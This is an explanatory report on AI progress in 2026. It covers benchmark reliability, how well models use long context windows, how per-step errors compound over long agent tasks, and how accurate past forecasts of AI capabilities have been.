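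Each field also has only 19 tasks on average, so one extra success raises a model's score in that field by about five percentage points, and its rank there can depend on one or two tasks. The overall score is more reliable, but still too imprecise for a three-point lead to mean much.

SemiAnalysis and its partners have a commercial interest in the results. The firm sells subscriptions to its research and promotes GDPx as a replacement for OpenAI's GDPval. In the launch article, *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) say they want to build the world's best benchmark for general work by AI agents. The tasks come from 14 start-ups that, according to Tamindir, sell training data to AI companies. Low scores in a field help advertise the data those start-ups sell, and a partner that had sold similar tasks to one developer could give that developer's model an advantage.

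SemiAnalysis also has a friendly relationship with OpenAI through a different benchmark, which an OpenAI vice-president endorses on the firm's *InferenceX™ supporters* page. That is no reason to think the firm favoured Astra, and it describes OpenAI's latest models as extremely unpleasant to work with. But a second group, with no data to sell, would need to repeat the finding to show that Astra is weak at software in general and not just on the 19 or so tasks tested.

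## How much better will new models handle long documents and long tasks?

New models will probably gain more from making better use of context windows of the current size than from having larger ones. A context window is the largest amount of text, in tokens, that a model accepts at once. TecAdmin lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and all four Gemini 4 models, and 1.05 million for GPT-6.2 Astra. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, which is longer than *War and Peace*.

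A model's effective length is the longest input on which it does about as well as on a short one, and this can be much shorter than its context window. Meta advertised a window of up to ten million tokens for Llama 4, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark* describes that window as barely useful for anything beyond simple word searches.

Long tasks are a related problem. Finding a clause in a 900-page contract requires a model to handle a long document. Building software over several hours requires it to carry out many steps while keeping track of a lot of text, much of which is its own earlier work.

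### Why long input is hard

Nearly all current language models use attention, a mechanism that connects each token with the ones before it. For every token, the model computes a key, which works like the label on a folder, and a value, which works like the folder's contents. It also computes a query and compares it with the keys of all the tokens so far. The better a key matches the query, the more the model uses that token's value.

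The number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of the input's length. Each layer makes about 500,000 comparisons for an input of 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a million tokens. The rest of the computation grows only in proportion to the length, so attention is a small part of the total for an email but can be most of it for a shelf of books.

The model also has to store the keys and values while it works. Suppose it has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes per number. That comes to about 330 kilobytes per token, so a single user with a million tokens needs about 330 gigabytes, in addition to the memory that holds the model.

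A developer can keep the stored keys and values and reuse them when the customer asks another question about the same text. This helps explain why OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens for new input to GPT-6.2 Astra but 40 cents for input it has already processed. Asking 100 separate questions about a million-token file would cost $800 without the discount and about $48 with it, excluding the charge for the answers.

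Long training examples are scarce too. Few documents run to a million tokens, and even in those, the few paragraphs before a word are usually enough to predict it. Developers can join a thousand short articles into one long example, but the later articles won't depend on the earlier ones. Writing good questions about long documents takes people a lot of time.

Even with enough memory and training, irrelevant text can get in the way. Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind has pointed out that giving more attention to one token leaves less for the others, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beats OpenAI's o3 model*. The model converts its match scores into shares that add up to 100%. If one relevant token scores 10 points higher than each of *n* irrelevant ones, its share of the attention is:

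e^10 / (e^10 + *n*)

| Irrelevant tokens | Share of attention on the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% |

Real models do many of these calculations side by side and can learn to score relevant tokens much higher, so they don't fail as badly as this. But the relevant token's score must still rise by 2.3 points for every tenfold increase in length to keep the same share. Savinov advises users to leave out text the model doesn't need.

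### What simple retrieval tests miss

The best-known test of long input is the "needle in a haystack". The tester hides a sentence such as "The secret ingredient is cardamom" in a long document about something else, then asks the model what the secret ingredient is. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) argues that the needle is easy to find because it is unrelated to the text around it, and that the task poorly represents real work. For the paper's own test, people who had read a novel wrote pairs of claims about it.

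The question about the ingredient also shares words with the answer, so a model can find the needle by matching them. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) removes this overlap. One of its needles states that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and make that connection while searching.

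GPT-4o answered 99.3% of the questions in *NoLiMa* correctly when the text was very short, but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its 128,000-token window. The paper counts a length as effective if the model keeps at least 85% of its score on short texts. By this rule, GPT-4o's effective length was 8,000 tokens.

Small models still have this problem. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that the NoLiMa score of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% to 17.2% as the input grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. On a more ordinary question-answering test, its score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%. Changing how the model handles the positions of tokens raised its NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1%, so a developer can improve how well a model reads long documents without enlarging its context window.

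*LongBench v2* tests more than the ability to find a fact in a text. Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) collected its 503 multiple-choice questions, on texts of 8,000 to two million words, with help from nearly 100 highly educated people. Some questions are about a long conversation and others about a collection of program files. The program files have a median length of 167,000 words, according to *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026).

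On a long-document test where guessing would score 25%, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7%, four points above people with a 15-minute limit. The result is encouraging for reasoning models, but a lawyer with a week to read the same file would be harder to beat. The longest texts also don't fit in a million-token window, so testers have to cut them, which may remove the passage that contains the answer.

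OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests whether a model can find and reproduce one piece of writing from a long conversation that contains several similar ones. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". If there are eight such poems, a model that finds them all but can't tell their order will pick the right one about an eighth of the time.

The score depends on the number of needles as well as the length of the text. LLM Stats lists GPT-5 at 95.2% with two needles and 128,000 tokens, where picking one of the two at random would be right half the time. That score isn't comparable to one for eight needles and a million tokens.

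### What improved in 2026

OpenAI's models became better at using long input within one year. The table gives successive models' scores on the second version of MRCR with eight needles.

| Model | Released | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to one million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 91.5% | 73.8% |
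| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 100% | 96.3% |

The scores for the first two models come from a blog post by CodingFleet, an AI coding service. The other scores come from OpenAI, which reports each model's best result at any effort setting.

The context window itself grew just before this. Harvey (2025), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*, puts GPT-5.2's window at 400,000 tokens, while *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) puts it at 256,000. The larger figure may include room for the model's answer. GPT-5.4 raised the window to about a million tokens in March 2026, and it has hardly changed since. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1.05 million tokens, according to *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, and so does GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's gains after March were therefore almost entirely in how well its models used the window.

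The gains were also uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than GPT-5.5 on the longest inputs, but GPT-6 Astra then made about 86% fewer errors than Sol. A forecaster who extrapolated the trend from April to July would have predicted no improvement.

A newer model can score worse than its predecessor. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 76% at one million tokens according to CodingFleet, or 78.3% according to Aigazine, which puts earlier Claude models at about 18.5%. Opus 4.7 then scored 32.2%, which CodingFleet calls a deliberate trade-off for honesty. The scores for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 may come from slightly different ranges of length, but that is unlikely to explain a drop of more than 40 points.

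A model that scores well at one length can do badly at a slightly greater one. In April 2025, o3 scored 100% on Fiction.live's test of story comprehension at 128,000 tokens, or about 300 pages of a novel. The Decoder reported in June that o3's accuracy collapsed at 192,000 tokens, or about 450 pages, which is near the limit of its 200,000-token window. An updated Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 90% at that length.

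Results near the limit are harder to find for the flagships of November 2026. Google compared models on GraphWalks, a test in which a model gets a long list of links between points and has to follow them from a starting point. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 96.2% and GPT-6 Astra 71.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. The article also gives 84.2% for "Gemini 4 Astra", presumably a mistake for Gemini 4 Argon. Without knowing how long the inputs were, we can't tell from these scores how well any of the models works at a million tokens.

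GPT-6 Astra found the right poem almost every time on the longest MRCR inputs, so the next OpenAI model can gain at most 3.7 points there. Astra made mistakes on more than a quarter of GraphWalks problems, where it had to combine many pieces of the input. The next model could therefore improve much more on tasks such as checking whether a clause on page 12 conflicts with another on page 700.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 can read about a million tokens but write at most 128,000 in one reply, so translating *War and Peace* would take at least six replies. TecAdmin reports that Gemini 4 models normally write up to about 64,000 tokens but can write up to a million with an option called long-decode.

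### Why small gains in accuracy allow much longer tasks

Suppose that a task has many steps, that the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and that one mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing *H* steps is *p*^*H*. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives the number of steps the model completes half the time:

*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

For an 80% success rate, 0.8 replaces 0.5.

| Chance of getting each step right | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
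|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. When errors are rare, *H*, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success, is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles *H*. If this formula held, halving the error rate every four months would be enough to double the time horizon every four months.

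Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short questions can make progress look slower than it is. A model that goes from 99% to 99.5% on such a test seems to have barely improved, but it can complete tasks twice as long. They admit that the formula is a simplification, and most of their paper reports an experiment on what happens in practice.

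One experiment used a task that required no planning or knowledge of facts, so that a model could fail only by making slips. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If the first two words were "apple" (20) and "chair" (−35), the right answers would be 20 and then −15.

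All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct by turn 15 when it had to answer without reasoning first. By the formula, that corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per step, well below its accuracy on the first step. Larger models stayed correct for more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

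### How mistakes lead to more mistakes

Accuracy fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues tested whether the models did worse just because the conversation was getting longer, or because it contained their own earlier mistakes.

To separate these, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was completely correct, so length caused some of the decline. It fell further as the researchers added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

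One likely reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text as plausibly as possible, and a wrong total is a plausible continuation of a page of wrong totals. Even very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, became less accurate when it contained mistakes.

Reasoning did keep earlier mistakes from causing new ones, at least on this task. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the right result rather than continue the pattern. The models also worked on each new turn without looking back at their earlier answers. For models that didn't reason, removing old turns from the conversation helped, but telling them to check their work helped only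 partly.

The researchers then measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last column of the table is calculated by using the formula to work backwards from their results.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

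GPT-5 could complete tasks 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could, though their implied accuracy per step differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. A test of 1,000 separate additions would hardly distinguish them, because Gemini would make about two mistakes and GPT-5 probably none. Users who were disappointed with GPT-5 would not have seen this difference in everyday questions either.

The experiment is much simpler than real work. A model doesn't have to add the numbers in order, so it could take shortcuts that a project with dependent steps wouldn't allow. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. But they also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one in which a model shops on a website.

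### When agents can repair their mistakes

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and independent of the others, and that the model never corrects an error. Self-conditioning violates the independence assumption and makes long tasks harder than the formula predicts, while correcting errors makes them easier.

Suppose a programming agent gets 99% of its steps right, and its tests catch nine out of ten mistakes, which it then fixes. Only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, so the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 693 steps, compared with 69 steps without the tests. Testing lengthens the tasks it can complete as much as making a tenth as many mistakes would, which is another advantage of work that a computer can check.

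Google's account of Gemini 4 Carbon is consistent with this. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, told Hindustan Times that the model had run for days on hard software problems and persisted through dead ends. An agent that could never recover from a mistake would be very unlikely to do that. But Google chose the examples and did not say how often such runs fail.

An agent can repair a mistake only if it notices it in time and can undo it. It can rewrite a faulty function many times, but it can't unsend an email to 5,000 customers. And if it misunderstands the request, it can pass all its own tests and still deliver the wrong product.

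Steps also differ in difficulty. If a model can do 99 steps of a task perfectly but has only a 50% chance of getting the other one right, it will complete the task half the time. Only improvement on that hard step will raise the rate. Users might therefore see no progress on the task from several generations of models, then a sudden jump when one of them learns the hard step.

### Summaries, notes and teams of agents

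A long task can fill even a million-token window, so developers have found ways to work with less text. The simplest is compaction, in which the model replaces its earlier work with a summary and continues. GPT-5.2 had a compaction feature in December 2025, according to LLM Stats' *GPT-5.2*.

Each summary loses some details, and the losses compound. If each keeps 90% of the details that will matter later, about 35% will survive ten summaries. OpenAI acknowledges that compaction can leave out why an attempted fix failed, so the agent may try it again.

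With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alternative in Codex, its programming tool. The model keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next, instead of repeatedly condensing everything into a single summary. It can also search its earlier windows for a test result or instruction that it didn't write down. OpenAI released this as an experimental feature and planned to make it the default within weeks.

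Better memory management can make a model cheaper as well as more capable. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a harness that kept the model's reasoning between requests and used compaction in long conversations. The cost fell from $26,000 to $19,000 because the model could reuse earlier work. The comparison doesn't show how much each feature contributed to the gain.

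Searching has its own weakness, since the model has to know what to look for. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extended NoLiMa to inputs of up to a million characters, roughly a quarter of a million tokens, and required models to cite the sentences that supported their answers. It attributes models' failures more to trouble finding the relevant text than to trouble reading it.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) attributes worse performance to length itself, even when the model finds the right passage. Both findings can be true, and they lead to similar advice. If an agent correctly identifies the three pages it needs, it will probably do better by reading only those than by rereading all 900.

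Another option is to divide the work among several agents, each with its own window. If ten agents each read 100,000 tokens, they make about a tenth as many attention comparisons in total as one agent that reads a million. TecAdmin reports that Gemini 4 Neon can direct a group of cheaper Gemini 4 Hydrogen agents in this way.

Anthropic's most ambitious example is an operating system built with Fable 5.2. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an engineer at the company gave the model an empty folder, and it coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days as they wrote, tested and reviewed code. The operating system starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and an installer.

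A thousand agents with million-token windows could together hold a billion tokens, but each could process at most a thousandth of them at once. The coordinating model has to rely on the agents' summaries, which leave out details. An operating system suits this arrangement because one agent can write the keyboard driver with little information about the login screen. A novel would be harder to divide because chapter 30 depends on what every character learned in the first 29.

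## How accurate have forecasts of new models been?

Year-ahead forecasts of the best benchmark scores have typically missed by about ten percentage points, and occasionally by 20 or nearly 40. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress. They badly underestimated it in language and mathematics in 2022, did much better in 2025, and seem to be underestimating it again in 2026.

Nearly all of these forecasts predicted the best score any model would achieve by a certain date. Few people have published scored forecasts of a named model, partly because fair rules for them are hard to write.

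### How to ask a question that can be scored

One attempt was a spreadsheet, probably from 2024, that invited people to forecast GPT-4.5 before it existed. It listed seven tests along with earlier results for comparison. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, GPT-3.5 had scored 28%, the best model so far 60% and human experts 74%. For each test, the sheet had space for three numbers:

- **10th percentile:** a score that GPT-4.5 has only a 10% chance of falling below.
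- **Median:** a score that GPT-4.5 is equally likely to beat or miss.
- **90th percentile:** a score that GPT-4.5 has only a 10% chance of beating.

Forecasters only had to give the median, but the other two numbers show how confident they were. Someone who answers 62%, 70% and 85% thinks there is an 80% chance that the score will be between 62% and 85%. One result can't show whether that 80% was right, but over many questions about 80% of the results should fall inside the forecaster's ranges. If only half of them do, the forecaster is overconfident.

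The questions on the sheet were about the best system based on GPT-4.5 six months after the model's release, including any improvements from later training. If OpenAI never released a model with that name, no forecast would count. If nobody ran GPT-4.5 on a particular test, the question about that test would have no answer. People could make forecasts for GPT-5 or for a fixed date instead.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, so the deadline would have been 27 August. At launch, GPT-4.5 scored 71.4% on GPQA. By the deadline, GPT-5 Pro had scored 88.4%. A forecast of 72% would have been 0.6 points too high for GPT-4.5 but 16 points too low for the best model available by the deadline.

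Questions about a date avoid this problem but need careful rules too. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (AI Digest, 2025) describes a survey about 2025 that accepted only single-attempt scores on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, because a working engineer can't see the hidden tests that would identify the best of several attempts. This rule excluded the 71.7% that OpenAI announced for o3 during the survey, which AI Digest understood to be the best of five attempts.

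Even a forecasting question with good rules can become impossible to score. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped persuasion from its ratings in April 2025.

### Large misses on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate forecasts. Contestants predicted the best scores language models would reach on four benchmarks at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

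| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The best MATH score was 6.9% when they made their predictions, and they expected it to pass 50% in 2025, but it did so in 2022.

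The jump came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. Google published Minerva's score on the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast would have looked much better, even though the forecasters' understanding of the technology would have been the same.

The prizes were small, about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could give. But better-paid forecasters were also too cautious. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a good record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast, and the 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt had been surprised by how high Hypermind's MATH forecasts were, and he suspected that most AI researchers would have predicted even less progress.

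He published his own forecasts for June 2023, which were much better. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his range, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where people post and update probabilities, was slightly better than his. Hypermind's contestants forecast MATH well this time but expected only about 72.5% on MMLU, and the result was again far outside their range.

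Steinhardt had also recorded where he expected the gains on MATH to come from. He could easily imagine a rise of 14 points, and by his count the actual rise was 18. Looking back, he attributed about eight points to training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, five to a larger model, four to a better balance between model size and training text, and two to more data. He subtracted one point because the new model had seen less specialised mathematical text than Minerva.

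He had anticipated most of these changes but had forgotten that the next model would probably have more training data and could be worse than the old one in some respects. Checking a forecast's reasons as well as its total is useful because mistakes that cancel out in one forecast can add up in the next.

By the end of 2024, the best MATH score was 94.8%. The final forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) was 95%. People could update their forecasts until the day the question closed, when most of the relevant results were already public, so a fair test would use forecasts from a year or more earlier.

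### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, held a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. The 169 participants included experts in relevant fields and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting many kinds of events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to AI developments that later occurred.

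| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a one-in-32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures one in 500. But these outcomes tend to happen together, since a model that reasons better will do better at both school competitions and the Olympiad. Each group's errors in the table are therefore closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

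Some superforecasters may have missed recent news. In the first round of the tournament, they gave about a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva reached 50% around the time they were answering, and they raised their forecasts in the later round.

Across all 38 of the tournament's questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, experts were only about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

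The typical individual forecaster did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. They did well partly because many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. In August 2021, the no-change rule would have predicted a score of 6.9% on the MATH benchmark for the following June, which was far too low, so its success on other questions is no reason to use it for AI.

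Combining people's forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. But the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the median was more accurate than assuming the trend would continue.

### Benchmarks, computers and research papers

The tournament had only a few AI questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), by Javier Prieto of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examines a Metaculus contest that had 111 questions about AI progress and offered prizes for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers.

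The forecasts were neither too high nor too low on average, but only because errors on different subjects balanced out. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both the growth in computing power and the number of new research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though that could be chance.

Prieto doubts that all of these measures are very informative about AI. Some of the computing questions were about a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations. The number of papers in any six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how quickly the field is growing.

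The forecasts were not very informative. Metaculus gave each one a log score, which is higher if the forecaster assigned more probability to what happened. A forecast that treats every allowed outcome as equally likely scores zero. The contest's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for similar numerical questions across the site, and about 30% of the forecasts scored zero or less.

The numerical questions in an earlier, smaller set of AI questions averaged 1.77. The forecasters were chosen from leading Metaculus users and AI safety experts, which may have helped, but the questions could also have been easier.

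### The survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey is the most useful record for judging recent forecasts because it collected forecasts of several abilities from 421 respondents and published the ranges as well as the medians. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The table compares the median forecasts with results that Epoch AI published after 2025 ended.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value shown | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
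|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
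| Americans who named technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

RE-Bench gives the code a model starts with a score of zero and a strong human solution a score of one. On the other four benchmarks, which use percentages, the median forecasts missed by an average of ten percentage points. This is close to the typical error of the statistical methods that forecasters use to extrapolate from past scores, although tests of those methods often covered shorter periods.

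Respondents were also fairly realistic about how wrong they might be. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of their 80% ranges contained the result. They were overconfident about revenue, where only 58% of the ranges contained it. Fewer than 40% of those who answered each question gave a usable range, and those who did may have been the more careful forecasters.

Some of the results are less certain than they appear in the table. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and an untested model might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the test at the end of the year differed from the one forecasters had made predictions about. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review, and the last column may still use the lower figure.

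The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open and reported a score of about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. Before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was below 24%, so o3 had beaten it before 2025 began. People who answered after the announcement tended to forecast too high a score. The two groups' errors nearly cancelled out, so the overall median was less than one percentage point from the result.

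The FrontierMath forecast would probably have been another large underestimate if AI Digest had closed the survey three weeks after opening it, and it would have been slightly too high if the survey had opened in January.

### Early results for 2026

A panel of experts made a larger error in one of its forecasts for 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025 that asked them to predict the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030.

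The expert forecast of 14% was clearly too low, but the gap is smaller than it looks because, as one reader pointed out, the hard section had only 15 problems. The forecast meant about two solved problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The top four models before it had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different problems.

Chance could explain some of this. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 such problems about one time in 20. Because the question was about the best of many models, a lucky score was even more likely.

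Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, covered a wider range of abilities. In January, Cotra (2026) named ten tasks, two in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of completing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year, and a 20% chance of completing the harder one. She reviewed these forecasts on 13 August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | Task given 80% | Status in August | Task given 20% | Status in August |
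|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | On track | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
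| Game design | Make a simple story game lasting two hours | Probably done | Make a text game of ten hours or more that matches an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper good enough for a top journal | Disputed |

Planned Obsolescence reports that AI has progressed much further in mathematics than the writer expected. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad, and AI agents settled more than a dozen open research questions with proofs or counterexamples that software could check. It is disputed whether an agent could write a journal paper on such a result, because some mathematicians doubt that it could explain the result well enough to publish.

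Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her conclusion depends on how early in the year the successes came and on her judgement of the unclear cases, because the tally alone doesn't show faster progress. If the short film appears by December and she counts the journal paper, AI will have completed four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones, as she expected.

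Cotra made those judgements with help from Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the models she was judging. Fable's first answer was that AI had already made a suitable four-minute film, but when Cotra asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

Her numerical forecasts support her conclusion better. In January, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 154, and her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 169. By late November, the two leading models scored about 174, a rise of about 20 points instead of the 15 she expected. Revisions to older scores probably explain only a small part of the difference.

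Cotra also predicted that METR's longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours, and by early March she thought this was clearly too low. But METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so it may never be possible to say how far off she was.

### How to grade a story about the future

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is harder to score than a survey because it tells a story. It predicted that AI companies would increasingly use AI to do their own research, leading to superhuman systems within about three years. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

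OpenAI's market value shows how such a grade works. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario predicted that leading companies would reach $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI took six months, reaching that value in October, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

The scenario's revenue prediction was closer. It gave the leading company annualised revenue of $18 billion by the end of 2025, and OpenAI had about $20 billion. One of the graders later said, in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

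The overall grade depends on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which had grown roughly as the authors expected. To keep this subject from dominating, they first averaged the grades within each subject and then combined those averages, which gave 58% to 66%. If each prediction counts equally, the average is 75% and the median is 84%.

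An error in the original publication also made one grade depend on which prediction is used. METR's 80% time horizon grew slightly faster than in a typical run of the authors' forecasting model that matched the story. But the authors had drawn the wrong line on a graph they shared, and the time horizon grew only 66% as fast as that line.

The forecasters may have graded themselves too harshly on how much AI speeds up AI research. They later decided that their starting estimate for early 2025 had been too high, partly because of a METR trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. One of them explained in a comment for the AI Futures Project that their estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year. Comparing the two therefore showed almost no progress, although they thought there had been a significant amount.

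They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace. For example, companies did advertise agents as personal assistants, and few people used them. The story was clearly wrong about the gap between competitors. It put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors now think the lead was two months at most. Descriptive predictions are easier to grade generously than numerical ones, particularly for the people who made them.

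### What separates good forecasts from bad ones

A surprisingly large share of the forecast errors comes from wrong starting values. AI Digest told its respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45% with o1. Respondents predicted a rise to 62%. Had they started from 45% and predicted the same improvement in log-odds, their forecast would have been 71%, and their error would have been 11 points instead of 20.

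The revenue question gave respondents an out-of-date starting value of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. Starting from $6.4 billion, that growth would have meant about $22 billion, still well below the $30.4 billion the companies reached.

Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high because some people started from o3's score of 71.7%, when the best score that counted under the survey's rules at the end of December 2024 was 62%. Someone who expected o3's score to rise to 88% would have predicted about 83% if they had started from 62%, which is two points above the result. Faulty problems in the benchmark may explain the rest of the error, though Epoch AI doubted this, partly because the many models it had tested had together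 solved 87% of the problems.

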